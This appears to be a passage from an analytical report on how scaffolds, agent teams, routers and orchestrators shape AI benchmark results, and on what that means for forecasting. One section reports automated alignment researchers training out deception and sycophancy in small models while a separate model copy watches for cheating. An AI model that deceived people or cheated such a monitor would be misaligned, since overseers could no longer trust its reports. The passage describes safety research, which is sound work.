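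Some models appear to do best in scaffolds from their own makers. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three scaffolds on ten long scenarios, which included building games and researching companies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's. That is a gain of 20.5 percentage points, or 40% (the paper reports it as 20.5%). GPT-5.2 led Claude by 6.6 points in the researchers' scaffold but trailed it by 17.8 in Anthropic's.

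The advantage was much smaller for GPT-5.2, which gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold. Among models from other companies, GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points in Anthropic's scaffold, while Kimi K2 Thinking lost 5.9. Li and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained their models for Anthropic's style of scaffold. The test had only ten scenarios, so a few unusual results could account for much of any one gap. METR's comparison, which used more tasks, found no such advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

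Before collecting any data for the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the runs affected by a software fault excluded, the results for Anthropic's models matched this prediction on the easier tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three models, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. This pattern fits Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6, which still benefited from an evaluator on tasks at the limit of its ability.

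Opus did almost equally well in the two more structured scaffolds, so its 28-point gap is essentially between those two and the plain loop, which had different tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. A model that can't reason at length before acting presumably gains more from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gap might be smaller in normal use.

### A pairing that neither average predicts

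In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce particular results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and ran several models on the resulting 39 tasks. The best and worst scores both came from runs with CORE-Agent, one of their scaffolds.

| Model | Its maker's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
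|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Some of these runs used different reasoning settings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a reversal, because in Codex GPT-5.4 scored within about five points of its usual result at every reasoning setting. Moving from OpenCode to CORE-Agent lowered GPT-5.4's score by 33 points and raised Opus 4.6's by 18. The average change was a drop of 8 points, which is far from the change for either model.

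Part of the mechanism can be seen in the run logs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from an image of a chart, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but the answer was right only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code and used a chart as a last resort. Agents that found and fixed the fault in a paper's code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents made fewer of these direct fixes in CORE-Agent than in Codex.

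A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.4 solved all 39 tasks in any one scaffold, but each model solved all of them across its scaffolds combined. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well they work.

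### Why the shares of variance disagree

Researchers often report what share of the variance in a set of scores (the average squared distance from their mean) comes from the model and what share comes from the scaffold. These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds a study includes. The table shows this by dividing up the variance of the nine average scores that Zhang and colleagues published for the slowed-down applications, first with all three models and then without DeepSeek. The last row divides up the variance of the 18 scores that Li and colleagues report. The table groups noise with the pairings because averages alone can't separate the two.

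| Scores | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed-down applications, three models | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| Slowed-down applications, without DeepSeek | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Ten long scenarios, six models | 58% | 13% | 29% |

Leaving out one weak model reduces the model's share from 79% to 28% and makes the scaffold look more important, even though the scaffolds are the same. Adding GPT-2 could raise the model's share again, and adding a scaffold that loses half the agent's files could raise the scaffold's share. In the last row, the pairings of model and scaffold account for more than twice as much variance as the scaffolds do on average, largely because Anthropic's scaffold helped Opus 4.5 much more than it helped most of the other models.

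Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how much models and scaffolds each contribute across 22 benchmarks. They used a method from educational measurement, treating scaffolds rather like examiners who might mark the same students differently. When they pooled nine of the benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds varied more, with a probability of about 50% either way. They found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve.

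They also estimated how far two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

agreement = (M + I/n) / (M + I/n + P + e/n).

M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and tasks, I is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, P is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, e is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. As n grows, the terms divided by n shrink toward zero, but P does not. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench, but these estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had been run with only two or three scaffolds. The true value for the web-browsing benchmark could plausibly be anything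 from almost zero to 0.58.

Model rankings are most consistent across scaffolds on CORE-Bench, even though GPT-5.4 lost over 40 points there in the wrong scaffold. Both findings can hold because Hardy and colleagues had data on 34 model configurations, while the reversal concerns a few of the strongest. A 20-point distortion from a scaffold can leave a model that solves 90% of the tasks ranked above one that solves 30%, yet reverse the order of two models that are both above 80%. The choice of scaffold can therefore matter little when comparing models across years of progress and a great deal when comparing this year's leading models.

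On τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did, the reverse of the usual result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the total variance and the model for 0.8%. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

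Each combination attempted 15 tasks once each, so the swing of 0.267 amounts to four tasks and is not statistically significant. Both shares are tiny because most of the variance lay between tasks. The 2.9% is not comparable with the 1.5% from the scientific tasks, because one is a share of the total variance and the other is a share of the variance that a statistical model explained.

The researchers' own benchmark gives a more extreme and more convincing example. An agent has to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this, and seven models from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5 submitted identical data. A script with no language model scored almost as well on the benchmark as the leading models. When the researchers made the models do the work themselves, four of the seven scored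 a perfect 1 on the task with duplicates, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. The model accounted for none of the variance in this scaffold's results until the researchers moved the work from the code to the model. But the code could do the work only because a programmer already knew the steps, and nobody knows the steps of a month of original research in advance.

The scaffold's measured contribution also depends on how the scaffold is defined. The measuring tool that raised Qwen's score by 8.3 points would count as part of the scaffold in most discussions of agents. In the study of scientific tasks, it would have counted as part of the environment and been available to every agent, so it could not have contributed to the 1.5% attributed to the scaffold.

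### From shares of variance to a forecast

Even a perfectly measured share of variance would not show how much an agent's ability depends on its scaffold, because it reflects only the differences among the scaffolds tested. Nearly every scaffold in these studies lets the model act, see the result and act again. If all of them were equally good, the scaffold's share would be zero, even though a model without one cannot open a file. Likewise, the model's share would be near zero in a study of five equally capable models, although all five were expensive to train.

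Training a model for a particular scaffold makes it even harder to separate their contributions. Suppose a developer spends months training a model inside its own product, and the model then scores 20 points lower in someone else's. Part of that gap comes from the training, and it might have disappeared or reversed if the developer had trained the model in the other scaffold. Swapping scaffolds around finished models can measure how well a model and a scaffold fit together. To measure what the scaffold itself adds, a researcher would have to train the same model separately for each scaffold, which is far too expensive for the most advanced models.

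A forecaster therefore cannot use 41.4% or 1.5% to adjust R₀, and needs the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain instead. None of these studies calculates it, but the Terminal-Bench results allow a rough comparison between the gain from a scaffold and the gain from a newer model, which stands in for extra compute. GPT-5 scored 35.2% in Terminus 2, a relatively simple scaffold, and 49.6% in Codex. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months after GPT-5, scored 54.0% in Terminus 2. Moving GPT-5 from Terminus 2 to Codex therefore raised the score about three quarters as much as replacing it with GPT-5.2 did. The advantage of Codex over Terminus 2 fell from 14.4 points with GPT-5 to 8.9 with GPT-5.2, so a forecaster who assumed that it would stay the same would have been wrong about GPT-5.2.

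## Evidence on teams of agents compared with a single agent

A scaffold can run several agents at once and have them divide a task, check each other's work or debate the answer. Copies of one model all come from the same training run, so a gain from using several copies doesn't contradict the single-model assumption. A team's success is evidence against the assumption only if its members are weaker models, or models with different training, and together they beat the best single model.

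A team usually produces several times as many tokens as a single agent, and the single agent might have improved just as much with the extra tokens. Giving both the same token budget separates the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using more tokens.

### Copies at a matched budget

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026; the journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and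 Anthropic on six benchmarks, in a total of 260 configurations (two benchmarks had only eight models, because Anthropic had retired one). In the main experiment, every agent in a team ran on the same model.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Team's score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised | 34.7% | +9.2% |
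| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | Hybrid | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid | 34.6% | −39.1% |

The worst result came from independent teams on the planning tasks, where the score fell by 70.0% to 17.0%. The average change across all types of team and benchmarks was −0.3%.

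The transcripts suggest why the results differ so much. A financial question often splits into independent parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team used much of its budget on messages, although one agent could finish the job in three turns.

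Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns that n agents take as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns, whereas a single agent took 7.2 on average. The fit relies mainly on data from small teams, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. The increase in turns matters for a company that wants to put a thousand copies of its model on one research project, but much less for a company that gives each copy its own project.

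The token budgets of teams and single agents matched only loosely. Both had about the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. But centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) with only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens might explain part of the teams' gain in finance, but they can't explain why teams did worse at planning, since having more tokens is an advantage.

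Kim and colleagues also estimated that, relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The figure is lower for centralised teams because an orchestrator catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Both figures come from an analysis of the transcripts and measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

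### The 45% rule

The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this holds generally, teams of copies will help less as models improve, and forecasters shouldn't assume that a nearly transformative model would gain as much from teamwork as today's models do.

The threshold comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score. In it, the effect of adding agents is

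0.040 − 0.236 × z,

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average, and the number of agents enters as a logarithm. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

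The regression as a whole has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. Kim and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration once. Then

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predicting no better than guessing the average. At 0.373, the typical error is √0.627, or 79%, of the error from guessing the average, so the regression removes only about a fifth of that error. Most of this improvement has little to do with coordination, since a simpler regression that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The other terms, including the one behind the 45% rule, add 0.013, which is much smaller than the standard deviation of R² across the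 five rounds, 0.170.

The regression is better at ranking the five arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out of the fit, though the fit included other configurations from the same benchmarks. For three newer models on the web research benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best, but a centralised or decentralised team beat the hybrid each time.

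The evidence that gains turn negative is also weaker than the number of configurations might suggest, because all 260 come from only six benchmarks. After a correction for this, the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the single agent's score by itself passes the correction most clearly, and its positive coefficient shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. A related term does remain significant after the correction, which suggests that amplified errors do more harm where the single agent is strong.

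The rule also correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a "practical selection rule" rather than a universal principle, which seems right.

### Agents that serve customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the rule on customer service tasks. It used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent must follow company policy and leave a database or the customer's device in the right state. In the team version, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on policy. All three ran on the same model.

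The team had a token budget of four times what the single agent used in a conversation at its 75th percentile for length. Even so, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). On the telecom tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.3% as a single agent and 10.7% as a team. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens.

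Under the rule, teams should help where the single agent is weak. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, the team matched the single agent in one combination, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still scored 10 points lower in the other.

Their team had a serious design fault. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only 25% of the planning agent's orders to change the database. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance. A fix raised the share to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment with it. They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each action under the same budget limit. It performed about as well as the ordinary single agent,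 and it beat the team by 24 and 8 points in the two combinations below 45%. So planning itself was not the problem. But this agent could see the tool descriptions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of hiding the descriptions.

The single agent was therefore the better choice at every level of capability tested, but this result holds only for this team and this simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, the team beat the single agent by 10 points in the combination that had tied.

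Yang and Shi could not determine whether coordination loses value as models improve. Testing this is harder than it looks, because a team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent happens to do badly in a test, its measured score is too low and the team's gain is too high, so the gain appears to fall with ability even when it doesn't. Suppose the true slope is β, and a share λ of the variation in single-agent scores reflects real differences. The measured slope then tends towards

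λβ − (1 − λ).

If λ were 0.9 and there were no true relationship, the slope would still be −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by measuring each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. They estimated a slope of −0.41, which would mean the team lost about 4 more points for every 10-point increase in ability. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, so the data are compatible with a steep decline or a moderate rise.

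### What a larger budget buys

Companies have reported much better results for teams, often without giving the single agent an equal budget. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans a search and sends out agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own context. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found them, while the single agent failed after a slow series of searches.

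Anthropic found that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". Teams may still have a real advantage, since a single agent's context fills up and it can't always use a token budget that four agents could. But upgrading the model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget, as a defender of compute-based forecasts would expect.

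The system combines two models, with Opus 4 leading a team of agents that mostly run on the weaker one. The result shows that Opus 4 achieves more with helpers and a bigger budget than it does alone, not that weaker models can beat the best one. Anthropic also considers most coding a poor fit for teams because fewer of its parts can run in parallel. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

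Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why copies might add little at a fixed budget. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on after reading C. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and a team that filters the material first may then do better. The theorem also doesn't limit what a different model can contribute, because a second model may recognise an answer in C that the first one misses.

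Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning in any arrangement.

### Teams of different models

Teams of different models bear more directly on the single-model assumption. Most experiments so far have combined general-purpose models, so they test whether a team benefits when its models make different mistakes, but not whether, for example, a language model and a protein model can together do what neither could do alone.

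*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes a small trial of 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. In the most favourable result for including weaker models, a team of one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent and two older Sonnet 3.7 agents scored 48%, compared with 43% for a team using only Sonnet 4.5. With 100 tasks, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The baselines are also unreliable, because the paper gives the centralised team of Sonnet 4.5 agents a score of 32% in one place and implies 43% in another. As a result, one mixed team appears 10 points better than that baseline by the first figure and a point worse by the second.

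Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger test with small open models. In each of 80 teams, three different models debated each question for three rounds and then voted. For comparison, the same three models gave nine independent answers in total and voted without discussion. Debating teams averaged 88.4% accuracy, and voting alone averaged 89.4%. Discussion helped mixed teams overturn 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. But asking for more independent answers was at least as effective and took fewer tokens.

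Ferreira and colleagues found 19 combinations of team and task in which a mixed team of weak and middling models scored at least 10 points higher than its best member did alone. Plain voting did even better in those cases. However, the best member had only one attempt at each question. Voting over nine answers from a single model raised the average score by about 7 points on academic questions and 8 on common-sense questions, so much of the teams' gain probably came from the extra attempts, which weakens the case against the single-model assumption. Combining weak models also did not make up for a lack of strong ones, since debating teams of three weak models averaged 75.6% and teams of three strong ones averaged 93.7%.

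The best evidence for mixing different models comes from forecasting world events. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked which five forecasts to average on 113 yes-or-no questions, choosing among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b they had fine-tuned for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third best by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a guess of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

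If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error of an average forecast p̄ is

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term is the disagreement between the forecasters, so the squared error of their average forecast is never larger than the mean of their separate errors, but it can be larger than the best forecaster's error. If two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and the event happens, their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. This is slightly better than the mean of their separate errors, 0.10, but worse than the better model's 0.04.

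To beat the best model over many questions, the other models must make different enough mistakes. If each forecast has error variance v, any two have correlation ρ, and none is biased, the average of n forecasts has variance v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Five forecasts from a strong model with v = 1 and ρ = 0.9 give a variance of 0.92. Five weaker models with v = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5 give 0.90, which is slightly better. Aitchison and colleagues found that most leading models are much more alike than that, except for Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams chosen partly for their different errors beat teams chosen only for their members' individual quality.

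Aitchison and colleagues' result is tentative. They picked the best of 101 combinations using the same questions on which they scored them, and they give no confidence intervals. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so they never compared the mixed team with five forecasts from the best model. If the advantage is real, it is a few points gained by combining models that were already about equally good. That would be useful to a forecasting company, but it would fall far short of showing that a group of much cheaper models can match a model that none of them could match alone.

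## Evidence on whether leading AI systems are one model or many

Experiments with teams mostly test designs that researchers set up for comparison, while the systems companies build for their own work, or sell as their best, show which designs they thought worth paying for. Many of the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 contain more than one trained model, but in the best-documented ones a few large general models do most of the difficult reasoning.

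| System | What it does | Separately trained models | What does the hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers (2026) | Look for ways to train safer models | Two, both Anthropic's | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Improves algorithms and mathematical constructions | Two, both Google's | The Gemini models, with search software selecting their best ideas |
| RSA-896 computation (2026) | Factored a 270-digit number | At least one, Anthropic's | An existing factoring program |
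| Fugu-Ultra (2026) | Directs other companies' models | At least four, from four companies | The models it directs |

The number of training runs is less certain than the number of models. The two Anthropic models may share some pre-training, and so may the two Gemini models, but companies seldom publish enough to tell. The models that Fugu-Ultra directs come from competing companies, so they presumably share no pre-training.

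### AI doing AI research

Many forecasters expect AI to transform the economy partly by speeding up AI research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on part of that research. The agents looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

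Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then started again in a fresh session, with notes on what it had already tried. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code to catch cheating. So the system had at least ten agents but only two sets of weights, and Opus 4.8 invented the methods.

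The agents also shared a forum and a leaderboard, which let them build on each other's code. On sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for a version without the forum. In a separate comparison, removing the literature review lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each removal reduced the improvement by between a quarter and a third. But the researchers ran each version only once, and the full system's two results differ by about as much as the forum appears to add.

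The agents' best methods beat the human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so the model didn't seem to need a person to choose a direction for it on these problems. All the problems had a clear numerical score, which much of AI research lacks.

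An earlier Anthropic study also ran nine research agents in parallel. After a combined 800 hours of work, costing about $18,000, they scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means a training method works as well as training on correct labels.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the 65% was not entirely due to Sonnet 5. Still, if companies adopt the practice, some of a finished model's behaviour will come from other models. A forecast that counts only the final training run leaves out the computation that went into those other models, though developers would usually have trained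 them anyway.

### Language models inside a search

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that finds new algorithms by imitating natural selection. Language models revise some of the better programs in a database, ordinary software runs and scores the new versions, and the best go into later prompts. Gemini Flash, which is fast and cheap, produces many ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro produces fewer but better ones. The user typically supplies the scoring program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

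Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous best known method for this case, from 1969.

AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, specialised in matrix multiplication, but for 4×4 matrices it had found improvements only in binary arithmetic. So two general models in a good scaffold overtook a specialised system in its own subject. This is a single case, and the newer system had newer models, but it is some evidence against the view that specialised models will reach transformative AI first.

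The same approach works outside Google. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. The Zarankiewicz problem is to find the largest number of ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely at inference time, with no training on the target problem. Some rival systems adjust a model's weights for each problem, in effect creating a new specialised model each time.

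People also do part of the work when AlphaEvolve is applied to a problem. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. Deciding what to score is part of the difficulty of a research problem, and the experts did that work.

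A proof checker is another component that takes no training compute. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proves that an algorithm with no random steps can factor a number N in time that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. The proof is about 35,000 lines long, but a program called Lean verifies it, so a reader has to check only the 13 lines that state the result. Rousseau built on a method from proofs that others had posted less than 24 hours earlier, including one from Anthropic of about 152,000 lines. Nobody had yet written a readable explanation of those proofs, but Lean let Rousseau rely on them before anyone had had time to understand them. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, however, so a person or another system has to find it.

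### When existing software does the work

The factoring records of September 2026 show that crediting a whole system's result to its model can be misleading. RSA numbers are large published products of two primes, and the difficulty of factoring them indicates how safe a common kind of encryption is. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number 16 days later.

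Hall asked in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* whether Lu had really done it with just "good old pencil and paper". The second record is the clearer case because Weis (2026) credits Claude directly in *RSA-896*.

technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, a Japanese account of the work, explains what Claude did. It adapted an existing program, CADO-NFS, to run on GPUs, and managed the computation on up to 2,048 of them when they had no other work. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs at a time. Claude did not make the underlying algorithm meaningfully faster. CADO-NFS is free software from a French research team, and as SciTechDaily reported, mathematicians had used it to set the previous record in 2020.

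Claude did the programming and supervision, while the factoring method came from decades of earlier mathematics. A forecaster who estimated how much training a model needs to factor a 270-digit number itself would be estimating the wrong thing, because a program did the factoring. Adapting a large program to new hardware and running it across two thousand chips still takes considerable skill, and a much weaker model might have failed. The result therefore required enough training to produce a good programmer, which is less than the result suggests.

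### Routers and orchestrators

Some products contain several models but use only one for a given request. *Интернет готовился к квантовой угрозе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report about Claude and encryption, describes a single mathematical query that made the AI switch to a less powerful model. Given the subject, the switch was probably a safeguard against misuse. Companies can also route requests between models to save money.

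Suppose a small model can handle 60% of requests, and a large one can handle 80%, including everything the small one can. Even with perfect routing between them, the system handles only 80%. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, routing cuts the cost by 54% compared with sending every request to the large model, but the most difficult requests still depend entirely on the large model. Routing lets the system handle more requests than its best model only if each model can handle some that the other can't.

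The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu, a family of orchestrators from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Each version is a trained language model that directs "more powerful" worker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The faster version, called simply Fugu, picks one worker at each turn. To train it, Sakana AI had every worker attempt each practice question several times. If r̄ⱼ is worker j's average reward on a question, the orchestrator learns to choose that worker with probability

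p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ / τ),

where a smaller τ puts more of the probability on the best worker. Sakana AI then refined the choices on complete coding tasks.

The slower version, Fugu-Ultra, writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it specifies the subtask, the worker and which earlier answers that worker may see. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a plan that led to the right answer, 0.5 for one that led to a wrong answer, and 0 for one the software could not read.

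In one example, a program rejected valid login codes after a user added a second device. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server but couldn't find the cause. Fugu-Ultra, the orchestrator, then gave the problem to GPT-5.5 for a fresh look, and GPT-5.5 found that the fault was in the user's software. Opus used that finding to work out the fix. The orchestrator chose well when to get a second opinion, while the worker models did the debugging.

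Sakana AI compared both versions with the three workers on 11 benchmarks. The table gives five of them and the average of all 11.

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
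| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Average of all 11 | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.8 (best on each benchmark) |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average of any single worker, 70.5. Fugu-Ultra's average is about 3.9 points higher, but using the best worker for each benchmark would achieve more than half of that gain. Combining the workers adds only about 1.5 points beyond that. A router can also choose badly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the faster version scored ten points lower than Opus 4.8 would have scored alone.

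Even these small gains are uncertain, because most of the workers' scores come from the workers' developers, who may have used different scaffolds. Fugu-Ultra can also call several workers to answer one question, so part of its advantage over a single model may come from extra computation, as in many experiments with teams.

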